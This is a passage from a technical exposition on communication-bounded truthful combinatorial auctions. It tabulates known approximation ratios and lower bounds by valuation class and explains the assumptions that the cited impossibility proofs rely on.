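The table gives approximation ratios, so 1 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. For different items, "short" means a number of bits polynomial in $m$. For identical units, it means polynomial in $\log m$ and the number of bidders.

| Valuations | Lottery | Best ratio known with short messages | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units of decreasing value | no | $1+\varepsilon$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ | exactly 1 is impossible |
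| Gross substitutes | no | order $\sqrt m$ | at least order $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ |
| XOS | no | order $\sqrt m$ | at least order $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ |
| General | no | order $m/\log m$ | at least order $m/\log m$ |
| XOS | yes | order $\log\log m$ | above 1.0001, from the case of two bidders |
| General | yes | order $\sqrt m$ | about $\sqrt m$, even for honest bidders |
| Two weighted matroid rank bidders | yes | 1.618 | above 1.0001 |

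For XOS bidders, Qiu reports a slightly better ratio, of order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$, for auctions that use no lottery and are truthful at least in ex post equilibrium.

### What the proofs assume

All the table's limits on dominant-strategy auctions assume that messages are public. The proofs no longer apply if every bidder communicates privately with the auctioneer, and Dobzinski and colleagues leave open what such auctions can achieve.

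The approximation bounds also assume that the auctioneer never pays a bidder. The threats in the proofs for many bidders rely on this assumption because it ensures that a bidder who gets nothing of value can't make a profit. In the proof for two bidders, the threat over the block works whatever Bob pays or receives, but the step that makes him reveal his 10 or 20 at the start needs the assumption too. If the auctioneer could pay bidders, it could try to compensate an honest bidder for a hostile reaction, as the payment of 2 did in the small tree. These payments would have to depend on what the bidders say, since the designer could deduct a flat gift to each bidder without changing anyone's incentives.

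Qiu also assumes that no bidder loses money when everyone is honest. The proof uses this to limit what a winner pays, as in the step where the special bidder pays at most 60 for 60 items. The proof doesn't cover an auction that sometimes charges an honest winner more than her value, but bidders would have good reason to avoid such an auction. Neither paper determines how much welfare an auction could gain by paying bidders or exposing them to losses.

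Qiu's proof for many bidders also makes a less obvious assumption, that values can span a huge range. An auction might begin by asking, for example, whether anyone's values exceed a billion. The proof handles each such question by narrowing the range to values for which everyone gives the same answer. For $m$ items and $c$ bits, the original range must therefore include values that differ by a factor of about $2^{2mc}$. With 1,000 items and a million bits, this factor has about 600 million digits. The proof doesn't cover an auction in which everyone knows that all values lie between 1 dollar and 1 billion dollars. The result for two bidders doesn't need such a range, because each item in it is worth either 0 or between 1/3 and $10m$.

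The bounds for many bidders cannot hold with only a few, because the ratio of the bundle sale is never worse than the number of bidders. The construction for general valuations uses about $(m/200\gamma)^2$ bidders, and the one for gross substitutes uses about half of $(m/\gamma)^{6/7}$.
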